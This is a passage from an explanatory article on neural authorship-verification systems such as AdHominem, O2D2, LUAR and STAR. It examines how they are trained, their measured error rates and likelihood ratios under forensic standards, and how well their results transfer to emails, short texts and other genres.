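| 2.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 3.40 | 5.76 | 0 |

After training, a distance below 2, the midpoint between the thresholds, means "same author", and a distance above 2 means "different authors". If training had used 2 as the only threshold, a same-author pair at 1.99 would have satisfied the formula, although a tiny change could have reversed the verdict. Using separate thresholds of 1 and 3 pushes the two kinds of pair further apart. It also gives users a rough warning, because the team treats verdicts based on distances between 1 and 3 as having low reliability. The pair at 1.66 falls in this range, although its verdict of "same author" was correct.

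The paper shows that a single writing habit can change the distance substantially. When the team changed "cuz" to "because" and "w/" to "with" in the first review, the distance rose only from 1.66 to 1.68. They then tested two much shorter reviews by another person, one of a microwave (59 tokens) and one of a knee brace (63 tokens), both of which used "&" for "and". Replacing a single "&" in the microwave review raised the distance from 1.60 to 2.30 and reversed a correct verdict. Both reviews were shorter than the 80-token minimum for the training data, so the effect may be smaller in longer texts, but anonymous messages are often this short.

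### Keeping subject matter out

The loss formula does not separate style from subject matter. People tend to return to the same subjects, so a network could reduce its penalties by treating two reviews of crime novels as probably the work of one author. Such a network would wrongly match crime novel reviews by two different people, and would fail to match one person's reviews of a novel and a kettle.

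Boenninghoff and colleagues tried to prevent this by sorting training pairs into four groups, according to whether the two reviews had the same author and whether they came from the same product category, and using equal numbers from each group. Half of the same-category pairs and half of the different-category pairs were therefore by a single author. A network that could recognise only product categories would be right 50% of the time.

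The two thresholds help with this balancing. Same-author reviews in one category and different-author reviews in different categories are usually easy to judge. Once such a pair is on the correct side of its threshold, its penalty is zero and it no longer affects the parameters. Training then concentrates on the hard pairs, which are same-author reviews in different categories and different-author reviews in the same category. The team also formed new pairs for each pass through the data, about 335,000 each time, so that the network did not keep seeing the same combinations.

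Balancing removes only the clue from the product category. The twenty-four categories describe topics only coarsely, and a person can write about a favourite subject in more than one of them. In the example pair, both reviews mention Gus Hall, a leader of the American Communist Party, and dwell on left-wing politics. A linguist might reasonably treat that as a clue in a real case, but it comes from content rather than style.

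The team later tested whether a successor system, trained on fan fiction (stories that fans write about existing characters), still held information about topic in its document vectors. Boenninghoff, Nickel and Kolossa (2021), in *O2D2*, trained an extra network to predict from the vectors whether two stories were based on the same original work, such as *Harry Potter*. It was right about 55% of the time, and they concluded that the vectors were nearly free of topic. This result is encouraging but not conclusive, because a different network might have recovered more, and *O2D2* also lists changes of topic as a major cause of errors.

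AdHominem's developers also split the reviews by author, so that no reviewer appeared in both the training and test data. Otherwise the network might have memorised particular reviewers, such as the one who writes about Gus Hall, and its test score would partly reflect that. The split matches casework, where the bookkeeper's emails will not have been in the training data. The team repeated the training five times, holding out a different group of authors each time, and AdHominem made about half as many errors as the older feature-counting methods.

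### Probabilities and a third answer

A distance of 1.66 is not a probability. *Deep Bayes Factor Scoring for Authorship Verification* (Boenninghoff, Rupp and colleagues, 2020), written for the 2020 PAN contest, added a statistical layer to AdHominem. The layer treats each document vector as the author's underlying style plus random noise, and assumes that both follow bell-shaped distributions. It then calculates a likelihood ratio, which is how likely the two vectors are if they share one underlying style, divided by how likely they are if they come from two different styles.

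The system turns this ratio into a probability of common authorship by assuming that half of all pairs share an author. That was true of the contest data, but police cannot assume it about a suspect. The likelihood ratio itself depends on the assumption about bell-shaped distributions and on how closely the training texts resemble those in the case.

The 2021 successor, O2D2, can also return the answer "undecidable", which is equivalent to an inconclusive result. Boenninghoff and colleagues trained a second network, on texts that the first had not seen, to recognise pairs that the first network got wrong or gave a probability close to 50%. The final system had 21 separately trained copies, because each training run starts from random values and produces a slightly different network. If most copies marked a pair as undecidable, the system gave no verdict. Otherwise it averaged the probabilities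 from the copies that had not marked it.

### Starting from a language model

AdHominem began training with ready-made vectors for single words and learned nearly everything else from reviews. Newer systems begin with a pretrained language model, a network that has learned general patterns of language from a very large collection of text. Developers then fine-tune it by continuing its training on texts with known authors.

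*Learning Universal Authorship Representations* (Rivera Soto, Miano and colleagues, 2021) introduced LUAR, one of the best-known neural networks for comparing authorship. LUAR builds on SBERT, a model for comparing the meanings of sentences. It can process several short texts by one author together, such as a set of the bookkeeper's emails. In training, it uses a random passage of 32 tokens from each of up to 16 texts. SBERT turns each passage into a vector, and further layers combine these into one vector of 512 numbers. LUAR compares two of these combined vectors by cosine similarity, which depends on the angle between them and is 1 when they point in the same direction.

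LUAR's training also differs from AdHominem's. Instead of judging one pair at a time against fixed thresholds, it uses batches of 256 collections, two from each of 128 authors. For each collection, the correct partner competes with 254 collections by other people. The loss is lowest when the partner takes nearly all of this share:

share = exp(similarity to the partner ÷ 0.01) ÷ sum of exp(similarity ÷ 0.01) over the other 255 collections

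Dividing the similarities by 0.01 magnifies small differences. Suppose the partner's similarity is 0.80 and only one wrong collection comes close. If that collection's similarity is 0.79, the partner's share is only about 73%, but if it is 0.75, the share is over 99%. Training therefore concentrates on the wrong collections that are hardest to tell from the partner. Kirby (2026), in *Contrastive Learning for Authorship Verification*, interprets this kind of training as a long series of small attribution problems in which the network has to find the right author among the candidates in the batch.

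STAR applies a similar method to a larger model, RoBERTa-large. Huertas-Tato, Martín and Camacho (2023), in *Understanding writing style in social media with a supervised contrastively pre-trained transformer*, trained the model on 4.5 million texts by 73,466 authors, drawn from books, blogs, Twitter and Reddit, with 16,384 texts in each batch. They aimed for a similarity of 1 between texts by the same author and 0 between texts by different authors.

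The variety of writers is meant to serve part of the purpose that balanced pairs served for AdHominem. According to *Can Authorship Representation Learning Capture Stylistic Features?* (2023), a diverse set of authors should steer a network towards features that stay constant in a person's writing rather than topics, which change, though separating style from topic completely may be impossible.

LUAR and STAR are still in use. *How Well Can Large Language Models Impersonate Individual Authors?* (2026) compared six models for representing style, five of them versions of LUAR or STAR. Neither model gives a yes-or-no verdict, so someone has to choose a threshold distance. When Nini and colleagues tested LUAR, they used the median distance between all the pairs in their training data. A laboratory that chose a different threshold could reach the opposite verdict on the same two texts.

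### Processing both texts together

AdHominem, LUAR and STAR encode each text separately. A model can instead process the two texts joined together, which lets it relate any word in the first to any word in the second. When Kirby trained models both ways on fan fiction, however, encoding the texts separately gave better results. Separate encoding also takes less computation in large searches. Comparing the threat with writing by 1,000 people requires 1,001 encodings and some simple arithmetic, while a model that takes both texts together has to process 1,000 pairs, each including the threat.

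Large language models, the kind behind chatbots, usually process both texts together. In *GerAV*, Kiefer, Leiter and colleagues (2026) gave several models two German texts and asked, "Are the following two texts written by the same author?" They requested a "Yes" or "No" answer and calculated a score by subtracting the probability the model assigned to "No" from the probability it assigned to "Yes". Probabilities of 0.55 for "Yes" and 0.40 for "No" would give a score of 0.15. Researchers can also tell the model to analyse the style of both texts before it answers.

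Prompting does not change a model's parameters. Kiefer and colleagues also fine-tuned open models on pairs with known answers, using LoRA, which trains a small set of additional parameters and leaves the original ones fixed. In *When Writing Style Drifts*, Kiefer, Balthes and colleagues (2026) applied the same method to a newer model with 31 billion parameters. In both studies, the fine-tuned models did better than models that were only prompted.

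Fine-tuned open models have practical advantages for forensic work. A laboratory can run them on its own computers without sending evidence to an outside company, keep the same version for later checks, and see the probabilities behind each answer. OpenAI did not make those probabilities available for GPT-5, so Kiefer and colleagues got only a "yes" or "no" from it, with no score for judging the strength of the evidence.

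## How often is the network wrong, and how much does its verdict prove?

A plain "yes" or "no" can count as evidence if someone has measured how often it is wrong. Boenninghoff and colleagues published AdHominem's error rates separately for pairs of reviews on the same topic and on different topics, which is enough to calculate how much a "same author" verdict proves. They did not do that calculation, so the likelihood ratios, probabilities and confidence bounds below are all derived from their error rates.

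### Errors on 42,000 pairs

The error rates below are averages over five test runs, each of which used about 42,000 pairs of reviews. The team balanced the test pairs like the training pairs, with a quarter in each combination of same or different author and same or different topic (product category).

For comparison, the team ran AdHominem's predecessor HRSN and three older methods that count features of style (Imposters, AVeer and GLAD). Those three had taken the top places in an earlier contest on a smaller set of longer Amazon reviews.

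| Pairs of reviews | Imposters | AVeer | GLAD | HRSN | AdHominem |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All pairs | 33.33% | 30.13% | 27.13% | 15.40% | 14.70% |
| Same author, same topic | 25.76% | 25.63% | 24.27% | 11.74% | 11.13% |
| Same author, different topics | 40.27% | 35.88% | 35.97% | 17.81% | 16.74% |
| Different authors, same topic | 42.54% | 36.37% | 30.28% | 22.20% | 21.24% |
| Different authors, different topics | 24.87% | 22.64% | 18.02% | 9.85% | 9.68% |

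Most of the gain over the older methods came with HRSN. AdHominem's additions, such as reading words character by character, cut the error rate by only another 0.7 percentage points. All five methods did worst on pairs of texts by one person on different topics and by two people on the same topic, where subject matter is misleading.

### The error that matters most to a defendant

AdHominem wrongly matched 21.24% of the pairs in which two people had written about the same topic. Its false positive rate was less than half as high when the two people had written about different topics.

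PCAST singled out false positives because they can lead directly to wrongful convictions. Those on matching topics are a particular danger, because shared subject matter is often what puts a person under suspicion. A threat to the manager of a housing charity leads police to people who write about the charity and its manager. If the bookkeeper is innocent and the police compare the threat with his invoices, the topics differ. If they then find an old complaint he wrote about the manager, it may look like better material for comparison, but it brings him closer to the 21% case. (The review figures only illustrate the problem here, since nobody measured them on threats.)

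Part of the imbalance arises because the developers set AdHominem's threshold at a distance of 2, whatever the topics. Matching topics shorten the distance for every pair, so the threshold is too lenient for same-topic pairs, producing more false accusations and missing fewer true authors. If the distances follow bell curves, a stricter threshold for those pairs could bring both error rates to about 16% (derived), lowering the false positive rate from 21% but raising the false negative rate from 11%.

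The developers set the decision threshold at the midpoint between the two training thresholds, which they had fixed in advance, as Boenninghoff and colleagues had already done with HRSN. This suits a contest in which both errors count equally. A criminal court treats a wrongful conviction as worse than a wrongful acquittal, so a laboratory might well want a stricter threshold, which it would have to choose before seeing the case. *Shifting decision thresholds can undermine the probative value and legal utility* discusses human examiners who might lower their standard when the other evidence against a suspect looks strong. That puts innocent suspects at greater risk, and the paper argues that examiners who do it should at least disclose it. The same applies to an analyst who can change the threshold in a program's settings.

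### What an ordinary verdict is worth

PCAST's way of turning a verdict into a likelihood ratio, sensitivity divided by false positive rate, works here too. On same-topic pairs AdHominem correctly matched 100 − 11.13 = 88.87% of the same-author pairs and wrongly matched 21.24% of the others:

88.87 ÷ 21.24 ≈ 4.2

| Topics of the two texts | "Same author" if one person wrote both | "Same author" if two people did | Likelihood ratio (derived) | Probability with ten equally likely authors (derived) |
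|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same | 88.87% | 21.24% | 4.2 | 32% |
| Different | 83.26% | 9.68% | 8.6 | 49% |
| Half of each | 86.07% | 15.46% | 5.6 | 38% |

The last column starts from prior odds of 1 to 9. Multiplying by 5.6 gives odds of 5.6 to 9, or a probability of about 38%. Counting expected matches gives the same result. If an analyst compares the threat with one text by each of the ten possible authors, the real writer matches 86% of the time, and on average 1.39 of the nine innocent people match too (9 × 15.46%). The real writer therefore accounts for 0.86 of about 2.25 expected matches. If software that is right 85% of the time matched the bookkeeper to the threat, he would still be more likely innocent than not, unless other evidence pointed to him.

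The overall ratio of 5.6 also fits no actual case, because it combines same-topic and different-topic comparisons and depends on the developers' decision to include equal numbers of each. An analyst can see whether the known and questioned texts share a topic, and should use the ratio for that kind of comparison.

A verdict of "different authors" is similarly strong evidence that two people wrote the texts. When the topics match, the network is about seven times as likely to give this verdict if two people wrote the texts than if one person did. When the topics differ, it is about five times as likely (derived). A defendant could fairly use the verdict, though it would not clear anyone by itself.

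The same calculation gives a "same author" verdict from the older methods a ratio of only 2.0 for Imposters, 2.3 for AVeer and 2.9 for GLAD. The neural network, AdHominem, improves on these, but its overall false positive rate of 15.46% is still about three times PCAST's ceiling of 5%.

*The Source and Soundness of PCAST's 5% Rule* (2017), a post on a forensic statistics blog, objects to that ceiling because the weight of a result depends on the test's sensitivity as well as its false positive rate. PCAST would reject a test with a false positive rate of 10% and a sensitivity of 70%, yet a positive result from it has a likelihood ratio of 7 and would raise a probability of 33% to 78%. The post asks why a jury should not hear that, provided it also hears the error rates. The objection is sound to the extent that AdHominem's ordinary verdict, with a slightly lower ratio of 5.6, still has some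 value as evidence. But the post assumes that "extensive experiments" have established the error rates, and one team's test on product reviews falls far short of that.

### Why half the pairs had the same author

Studies in this field normally use equal numbers of same-author and different-author pairs. *A Step Towards Interpretable Authorship Verification* (2020), the paper on another verification method called TAVeer, gave every known author one case of each kind. *Residualized Similarity for Faithfully Explainable Authorship Verification* (Zeng, Alipoormolabashi and colleagues, 2025) also used a one-to-one ratio.

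Testing on equal numbers of same-author and different-author pairs doesn't distort the false positive and false negative rates, because each describes only one kind of pair, but it does affect any figure that mixes the two. In AdHominem's test, a "same author" verdict was right about 85% of the time (derived), but only because half of the pairs had the same author. This figure falls sharply when true cases are rare. *Language ID in the Wild* (2020), a paper on software that identifies the language of web pages, describes a hypothetical detector that finds 99% of pages in a rare language and wrongly flags only 0.01% of other pages. If 10,000 of the 100 billion pages on the web are in that language, the detector finds 9,900 of them but also flags about 10 million others, so fewer than one flagged page in a thousand is correct. With AdHominem's overall rates and one true author among 100 people,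 about 5% of the "same author" verdicts would be right (derived).

### Have newer networks done better?

Few of the newer tests separate the hard pairs from the easy ones. Many report the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a random same-author pair gets a higher similarity score than a random different-author pair. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. Zeng and colleagues got 0.91 on Amazon reviews with a fine-tuned version of the style model LUAR, against 0.71 for a system that used only countable grammatical features. *How Well Can Large Language Models Impersonate Individual Authors?* tested six style models on much longer reviews of about 700 words, using 2,144 same-author pairs and 2,144 different-author pairs. The best was a version of LUAR, with an AUC of 0.961.

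An AUC implies an error rate if the scores of same-author and different-author pairs follow bell curves of equal width. On that assumption, an AUC of 0.91 corresponds to errors on about 17% of pairs and 0.961 to about 11% (derived). The reviews in Zeng's test could be as short as 20 words, so 17% may be a better result than AdHominem's 14.70% on reviews of at least 80 tokens. The 11% came from texts nearly six times as long as the threat to the charity manager. In that collection, no author had two reviews in the same category, and the different-author pairs were drawn at random across 17 categories. Most of those pairs would therefore have differed in topic, so the test included few of the comparisons on which AdHominem made the most errors.

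*AuthBench* (Huang, Zhang and Cardie, 2026) tested 47 neural models on texts in ten languages, without further training. A version of Meta's Llama 3.1 did best at verification, with an equal error rate of 7.6%, the level at which the false positive and false negative rates match. This implies a likelihood ratio of about 12 (derived). However, the pool mixes languages and genres, so many of the different-author pairs were probably easy to tell apart, such as a Korean news story and an English blog post. The study also calculated the rate over all the pairs in a large pool, not a balanced sample. With 21,808 candidates for each questioned text, a false positive rate of 7.6% means more than 1,600 wrong matches per questioned text (derived). When the models searched the pool, the best one put a text by the right author in its top five for only about a quarter of the questioned texts.

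*STEB* (2026), a benchmark for models of writing style, has a similar spread behind its average scores. On problems from the 2022 to 2026 PAN contests, STAR scored 88 out of 100 on the easy set and 58 on the hard one, while LUAR scored 87 and 61.

### Fewer answers, fewer errors

Another way to reduce errors is to treat verdicts as inconclusive when the distance is between 1 and 3, a range the developers rated as having low reliability. Boenninghoff and colleagues found that the error rate fell from 14.70% to 0.84% on the remaining pairs, which made up only 21.3% of the total.

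| Pairs of reviews | Got a confident answer | Wrong among those | Got a confident "same author", as a share of all such pairs (derived) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same author, same topic | 14.66% | 1.05% | 14.5% |
| Same author, different topics | 13.35% | 2.74% | 13.0% |
| Different authors, same topic | 20.93% | 0.81% | 0.17% |
| Different authors, different topics | 36.25% | 0.09% | 0.03% |

The last column is the one to use for a likelihood ratio. If one person wrote two texts on the same topic, the chance of a confident, correct match is 14.66% × 98.95%, or 14.5%. If two people wrote them, the chance of a confident false match is 20.93% × 0.81%, or 0.17%. The ratio is about 86 (derived from unrounded figures). With ten equally likely authors, a confident match would raise the probability that the matched person is the author to about 90%, compared with 32% for an ordinary same-topic verdict.

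The ratio has to account for how often each kind of pair gets a confident answer. Different-author pairs on the same topic get one 20.93% of the time, against 14.66% for same-author pairs, so getting a confident answer is itself slight evidence for different authors. Dividing the two rates among confident answers only, 98.95% by 0.81%, ignores this and gives too high a ratio, 122.

On different topics, the ratio for a confident match is about 400 (derived), but this figure depends on very few errors. An error rate of 0.09% amounts to three or four wrong answers in each test set, and two or three more would cut the ratio nearly in half.

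The system seldom gives such strong results. Only about 15% of same-author pairs on the same topic get a confident match, so if the bookkeeper did write the threat, a test like this would usually fail to show it. PCAST advised suspicion of tests with very low sensitivity, because false positives may match or outnumber the rare correct results. It called it a fallacy to argue that such a test seldom succeeds but did succeed this time. The ratio of 86 already accounts for the low sensitivity, but because correct matches are rare, a small increase in false ones would greatly reduce it. If 1% of different-author pairs on the same topic got a confident wrong match, instead of 0.17%, the ratio would fall to about 15 (derived).

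Most pairs have distances in the middle range. For these, an analyst can report a verdict based on which side of 2 the distance falls, or report only that the result was inconclusive. Verdicts in this range were wrong about 18% of the time, and a "same author" verdict has a likelihood ratio of about 3.5 on same-topic pairs (derived). An inconclusive result is almost worthless as evidence, because it is only about 1.1 times as probable for same-author pairs on the same topic as for different-author pairs (derived).

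*Validity of forensic cartridge-case comparisons* (Guyll, Madon and colleagues, 2023) found that firearms examiners' inconclusive answers were frequent and pointed towards different guns, which favours the defence. It concluded that a technique should be judged by its rates of correct and inconclusive answers as well as its error rate. AdHominem's error rate was 0.84%, but it gave a firm answer on only 21% of different-author pairs with the same topic. Fingerprint examiners in the FBI's study gave a firm answer on about 89% of different-source pairs (derived).

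### PCAST's rules applied to the hardest pairs

PCAST's rules for reporting errors are to exclude inconclusive answers and to quote the upper 95% confidence bound. Under these rules, the error rate a jury hears for texts by different authors on the same topic should be based on 0.81%, not 0.17%.

Each test set of 42,000 pairs had about 10,500 of this kind. The network gave a confident answer for 20.93% of them, or about 2,200 conclusive pairs, and its error rate of 0.81% on those pairs implies about 18 false positives. The upper bound on the error rate is about 1.2%, or roughly 1 in 80 (derived). If the true rate were that high, a test of 2,200 independent pairs would have only a 5% chance of producing 18 errors or fewer.

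This is well below PCAST's 5% ceiling and falls between the bounds for the two fingerprint studies, 1 in 306 and 1 in 18. Using the upper bound instead of the observed rate lowers the likelihood ratio for a confident match from 86 to about 57 (derived). On these numbers alone, AdHominem would seem reliable enough for a court to take seriously, as long as only its confident answers were used.

### How solid are the numbers?

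The 1.2% bound holds only if the 2,200 pairs are independent, but some may share authors. Boenninghoff and colleagues limited how many reviews each person contributed but did not report how many people wrote the test pairs. Fogliato, Patil and Perona (2023) studied this problem with face recognition in *Confidence Intervals for Error Rates in 1:1 Matching Tasks*. In one of their simulations, 50 people with five photographs each provide more than 30,000 different-person comparisons (derived), which overlap because they reuse the same people. Standard formulas that treat the comparisons as independent then give intervals that are too narrow. The team recommends a Wilson interval adjusted for the overlap.

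Overlap among the 2,200 pairs would have to be severe to change the conclusion, though. The upper bound would be about 1.4% if they were equivalent to 1,100 independent pairs and just under 3% if they were equivalent to 220 (both derived), which is still below 5%.

If the pairs were independent, chance alone would make the confident error rate vary between the five test runs with a standard deviation of about 0.19 percentage points (derived). The observed figure was 0.20, so there is no sign that the pairs are dependent, although five runs allow only a rough check.

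For the ordinary verdicts, by contrast, the false positive rate on same-topic pairs varied by 1.03 points across the five trained networks, where chance would give about 0.40. But the overall error rate varied by only 0.16 points, almost exactly what chance predicts. The most likely explanation is that some networks were stricter than others, so they made fewer false positives but more false negatives, and the total hardly changed. A laboratory would use one particular network, so it would need that network's error rates rather than an average over all five.

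The developers also ran the test themselves, choosing the data, how to form pairs, the two thresholds and what counted as a confident answer. Nothing suggests that they adjusted the thresholds to improve the results. Still, the test does not meet PCAST's conditions on independent testers, repetition by separate groups and realistic samples, and the 1.2% figure does not automatically apply to other kinds of text.

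Human examiners may behave differently when they know they are being tested, but software does not, so AdHominem's results avoid one weakness of the fingerprint studies. They still depend on how the test was built. *Assessing the foundations of forensic identification evidence* (Scurich and Albright, 2026) discusses a firearms proficiency test with a false positive rate of nearly 20%, and argues that such results support conclusions about real-world performance only as far as the test's design and scoring allow. The same limit applies to a rate of 0.81%.

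### An average is not the error rate for one case

Even a perfectly measured average error rate can be wrong for a particular defendant's case, because errors tend to cluster. In *Accuracy of comparison decisions by forensic firearms examiners*, 173 examiners made 8,640 comparisons, and a small number of them made most of the mistakes. Four out of five made no false positive or false negative errors on bullets. The study's average therefore overstated the error rate of most examiners and greatly understated that of a few.

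AdHominem's false matches may be concentrated among certain writers. Someone with an unremarkable style, common spelling mistakes and common phrases is presumably easier to confuse with other people. Suppose the software wrongly matched nine-tenths of innocent writers 10% of the time and the other tenth 65% of the time. The average would be 15.5%, almost the same as AdHominem's actual false positive rate. If an expert quoted that average, a defendant from the second group would face more than four times the quoted risk. The published tables cannot show whether this happens, because they do not break the errors down by author.

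The team also did not publish separate results for short reviews, even though a single "&" was enough to reverse the verdict on the microwave review. The threat to the charity manager is less than half as long as the average review, so the network's error rate on texts that short is probably higher than average, by an unknown amount.

The known texts also differ from those in AdHominem's test, which compared one review with one other review, while the charity has forty of the bookkeeper's emails. An analyst who compared the threat with each email separately, and reported any confident match, would be running forty tests. If the bookkeeper were innocent and every comparison had the same-topic error rate of 0.17%, the chance of at least one confident false match would be about 6.6% (derived), roughly forty times the rate for a single comparison. The real increase would be smaller because emails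 by one person resemble each other. An analyst could instead join the emails into one long text, as HRSN's developers did with their known documents, but that text would be much longer than any review in AdHominem's test. Either way, the published error rate would be for a different procedure from the analyst's.

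## Do results on product reviews hold for other kinds of text?

AdHominem's 14.70% error rate comes from tests on product reviews and could be very different on emails or threats. Several teams have measured how much results change from one kind of text to another, but few used texts from criminal cases.

### The same design on four kinds of text

Tyo, Dhingra and Lipton (2022), in *On the State of the Art in Authorship Attribution and Authorship Verification*, ran several methods on the same collections and scored them the same way. One was AdHominem's network, and another was BERT, a pretrained language model that they fine-tuned to give similar vectors to texts by the same author. A much simpler method used counts of n-grams (short runs of characters or parts of speech) and a few summary statistics, and fed the differences between two texts into an ordinary statistical classifier. The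 table gives each method's AUC, where 0.5 is no better than guessing.

| Kind of text | Average length in words | N-grams | AdHominem's network | BERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fan fiction | 3,922 | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| Books | 66,350 | 0.87 | 0.91 | 0.96 |
| Amazon reviews | 63 | 0.77 | 0.87 | 0.89 |
| Blog posts | 233 | 0.54 | 0.86 | 0.92 |

The three methods performed about equally well on fan fiction, but on blog posts the n-gram method was barely better than guessing. If scores follow bell curves of equal width, AdHominem's network would be wrong on about 9% of the fan fiction pairs and 22% of the blog pairs (derived).

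No single error rate applies even to Amazon reviews. The AUC of 0.87 corresponds to errors on about 21% of pairs (derived), compared with 14.70% in the developers' own test. Tyo and colleagues' reviews averaged 63 words and the developers' averaged 282 tokens, so length probably explains much of the gap. The 120-word threat to the charity manager is between the two in length.

These figures still overstate how well the methods work on unfamiliar kinds of text, because Tyo and colleagues trained each method afresh on each kind. Hosseinia and Mukherjee had done the same with reviews, essays, novels and machine-learning articles. Such tests measure how well a design works after training on the right kind of text. A police laboratory does not have hundreds of thousands of threats by known authors to train on, so it would probably have to use a network trained on something else.

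### Moving a trained network to unfamiliar text

In the 2021 paper that introduced LUAR, Rivera Soto and colleagues trained a network on one of three sources (Amazon reviews, fan fiction and Reddit comments) and tested it on the others without further training. The network transferred surprisingly well between some sources and poorly between others. Tyo and colleagues thought that the results reflected the three collections more than any universal representation of style.

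The PAN contests are a harsher test, because the organisers changed the material but kept the entrants' software. In 2020, when AdHominem won, the texts were fan fiction, and the authors and fictional worlds in the test also appeared in the training data. *Overview of the Cross-Domain Authorship Verification Task at PAN 2021* (Kestemont, Manjavacas and colleagues, 2021) describes how the organisers removed that advantage the next year by using 19,999 pairs of stories with new authors and new fictional worlds. AdHominem's successor, O2D2, won with an AUC of 0.987 and scored about 95% on an accuracy measure that gives partial credit for declining to answer. A system that used hand-picked features and no neural network reached an AUC of 0.972. The organisers concluded that verifying unfamiliar authors was not necessarily harder than verifying familiar ones, at least for fan fiction.

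In 2022 the organisers replaced the stories with essays, emails, text messages and business memos by 112 people, and paired texts of different kinds. Half of the 10,478 test pairs had the same author. Stamatatos, Kestemont and colleagues (2022), in *Overview of the Authorship Verification Task at PAN 2022*, ran the three best systems from 2021, unmodified, on these pairs.

| System from 2021 | AUC on fan fiction | AUC on the 2022 pairs | "Same author" | "Different authors" | No answer |
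|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| O2D2 | 0.987 | 0.513 | 10 | 10,370 | 98 |
| Network comparing word graphs | 0.970 | 0.538 | 309 | 9,295 | 874 |
| Hand-picked features | 0.972 | 0.488 | 57 | 10,421 | 0 |

O2D2's AUC fell from nearly perfect to little better than chance, and it identified at most 10 of the 5,239 same-author pairs. A different threshold would not have solved the problem, because AUC does not depend on the threshold.

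O2D2 marked only 98 of the 10,478 pairs as undecidable, fewer than 1%, although the texts were quite unlike the stories in its training data. A laboratory therefore cannot rely on the software to flag a case that differs from the data it was trained on.

Nearly all of O2D2's mistakes were false negatives, but another method could produce mostly false positives. The organisers' simple n-gram baseline returned "same author" 9,199 times and "different authors" 17 times.

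The seven teams that entered in 2022 had 12,264 training pairs of the right kind but did only slightly better, with a best AUC of 0.598. Based on the published scores, that system gave a "same author" verdict on about 58% of same-author pairs and 44% of different-author pairs. This is a likelihood ratio of 1.3 (derived), so a jury that understood the verdict would give it very little weight.

The organisers were surprised that their n-gram baseline ranked first overall, and suggested that traditional methods might still suit this task better than deep learning. The ranking is weak evidence for that, because the baseline was right on only about half of the pairs it answered (derived). It did well partly because the final score included F1, which combines the share of same-author pairs a method finds with the share of its "same author" verdicts that are correct. Software that always answers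 "same author" gets an F1 of 0.667 when half of the pairs have the same author, and the baseline got 0.669.

The 2022 test is closer to casework than fan fiction is, since comparing a threat with invoices also means comparing different kinds of text. The text-message samples averaged about 600 characters, roughly the length of the threat. However, only 56 writers produced the texts in all 10,478 pairs. PAN's *Authorship Verification 2023* (2023) added interviews and transcribed speeches to the essays and emails. From 2024 the contest turned towards detecting AI-generated text, judging by the titles in the updated bibliography of *Authorship identification under domain shift* (2023).

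### Reviews may be the easy case

Newer systems do better on other kinds of text. Kiefer and colleagues tested seven methods on more than 150,000 pairs of German texts from a fan-fiction website, where the same people wrote stories, forum posts and reviews of each other's stories. Gemma, a language model they fine-tuned, performed best overall.

When training and test texts were of the same kind, the best F1 scores were 0.89 for reviews, 0.80 for stories and 0.78 for forum posts. If a method makes its two kinds of error equally often, its F1 equals the share of pairs it gets right. On that assumption, these scores correspond to likelihood ratios of about 8, 4 and 3.5 (derived).

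The reviews averaged only 184 words and the stories 1,358, so length cannot explain why reviews were easier. Kiefer and colleagues checked this by adjusting every text to 500 words and using equal amounts of training data. Reviews still scored higher, at 0.86 against 0.74 for both other kinds of text. These reviews were comments to amateur authors, written in German, not product reviews. The result still suggests that AdHominem's developers may have chosen one of the easier kinds of text by using reviews.

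Gemma's F1 on reviews dropped by about 0.2 when its training data consisted of stories or forum posts. The team's analysis of more than 4,000 countable features helps to explain such losses. They compared how much each feature varied within one person's writing across genres with how much it varied between people:

stability = 1 − (variation within one author across genres ÷ variation between authors)

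A feature with a stability near 1 stays constant for each person and differs between people. A feature with a stability below 0 varies more within a person than between people, so it is misleading evidence of authorship. Stability was positive for 85% of the features between reviews and forum posts, but for only 48% between reviews and stories. Many pairs of common words and some punctuation habits, such as repeated exclamation marks, were stable. Many four-character strings were among the least stable features, so methods that rely on them may be less reliable across different kinds of text.

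Kiefer and colleagues also tested English news articles and tweets by the same writers. A style model with its threshold set on articles scored 0.88 on pairs of articles but 0.69 when one text was an article and the other a tweet. Fine-tuned Gemma scored 0.87 on the mixed pairs. Llama 3, which an earlier team had only prompted, scored 0.77 on articles and 0.40 on mixed pairs. Language models can therefore verify authorship well across genres, but a laboratory could not assume this of a model not trained for the task.

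Although German and English showed a similar pattern, a system trained on one language may not work on the other. The same group's earlier research found that training on the target language was essential for high performance.

### Length, time and subject matter

Short texts give every method less evidence. In *Assessing the Applicability of Authorship Verification Methods*, Halvani, Winter and Graner (2019) tested twelve older methods on hard cases, including informal chats of 250 characters, or about 45 words. The best method was 72.7% accurate on the chats, which corresponds to a likelihood ratio of about 2.7 if the errors were evenly split (derived). All twelve were prone to errors when the two texts had different topics.

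People's writing also changes over the years. Kiefer and colleagues grouped pairs of texts by the time between them and found that F1 on reviews fell from 0.90 for texts less than a year apart to 0.69 for texts nine to ten years apart. That would reduce the likelihood ratio of a "same author" verdict from about 9 to 2.2 (derived). Much of the drop came soon after the first year. F1 fell less for stories and forum posts, by about 0.08.

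In contrast, some of the methods that Halvani and colleagues tested were right more than 75% of the time on scientific papers written 15.6 years apart on average. Scientific prose may change less than online chat because journals and editors impose conventions on it. The bookkeeper left the charity a month before the threat, so time should matter little if the police use his recent emails. It would matter much more if they had only letters from ten years earlier.

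### Copied text, disguise and AI

Emails contain passages that the sender did not write, such as signatures, legal notices, quoted replies and standard wording about payment terms. If the bookkeeper and a colleague both used the charity's template for overdue invoices, software might mistake the template for a shared personal style. Kiefer and colleagues removed message closings and usernames from their texts before testing.

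Tyo and colleagues found about 160,000 exact duplicates in a widely used collection of blog posts. BERT picked the right author from 50 bloggers 64.3% of the time with the duplicates included and 74.95% of the time with them removed. Duplicates could also raise accuracy if the same post by one author appeared in both the training and the test data. An error rate measured on cleaned text may therefore not apply to an email that an analyst has not cleaned in the same way.

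None of these tests measured errors on deliberately disguised writing, although PAN ran contests between 2016 and 2018 in which teams built software to paraphrase a text so that nobody could identify its author. A writer who suppresses their habits makes a false negative more likely, while someone who imitates the bookkeeper's emails makes a false positive more likely. Imitation is the greater danger to an innocent suspect, and a former colleague with access to the charity's inbox would have plenty of examples to copy.

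Writing with a chatbot might have similar effects even when the writer doesn't mean to deceive. Kiefer and colleagues cite Richburg, Bao and Carpuat (2024), whose research suggests that AI assistance makes different people's writing more alike and so increases false positives. If the bookkeeper had used a chatbot to polish his work emails, they would also be a poor record of how he writes when angry.

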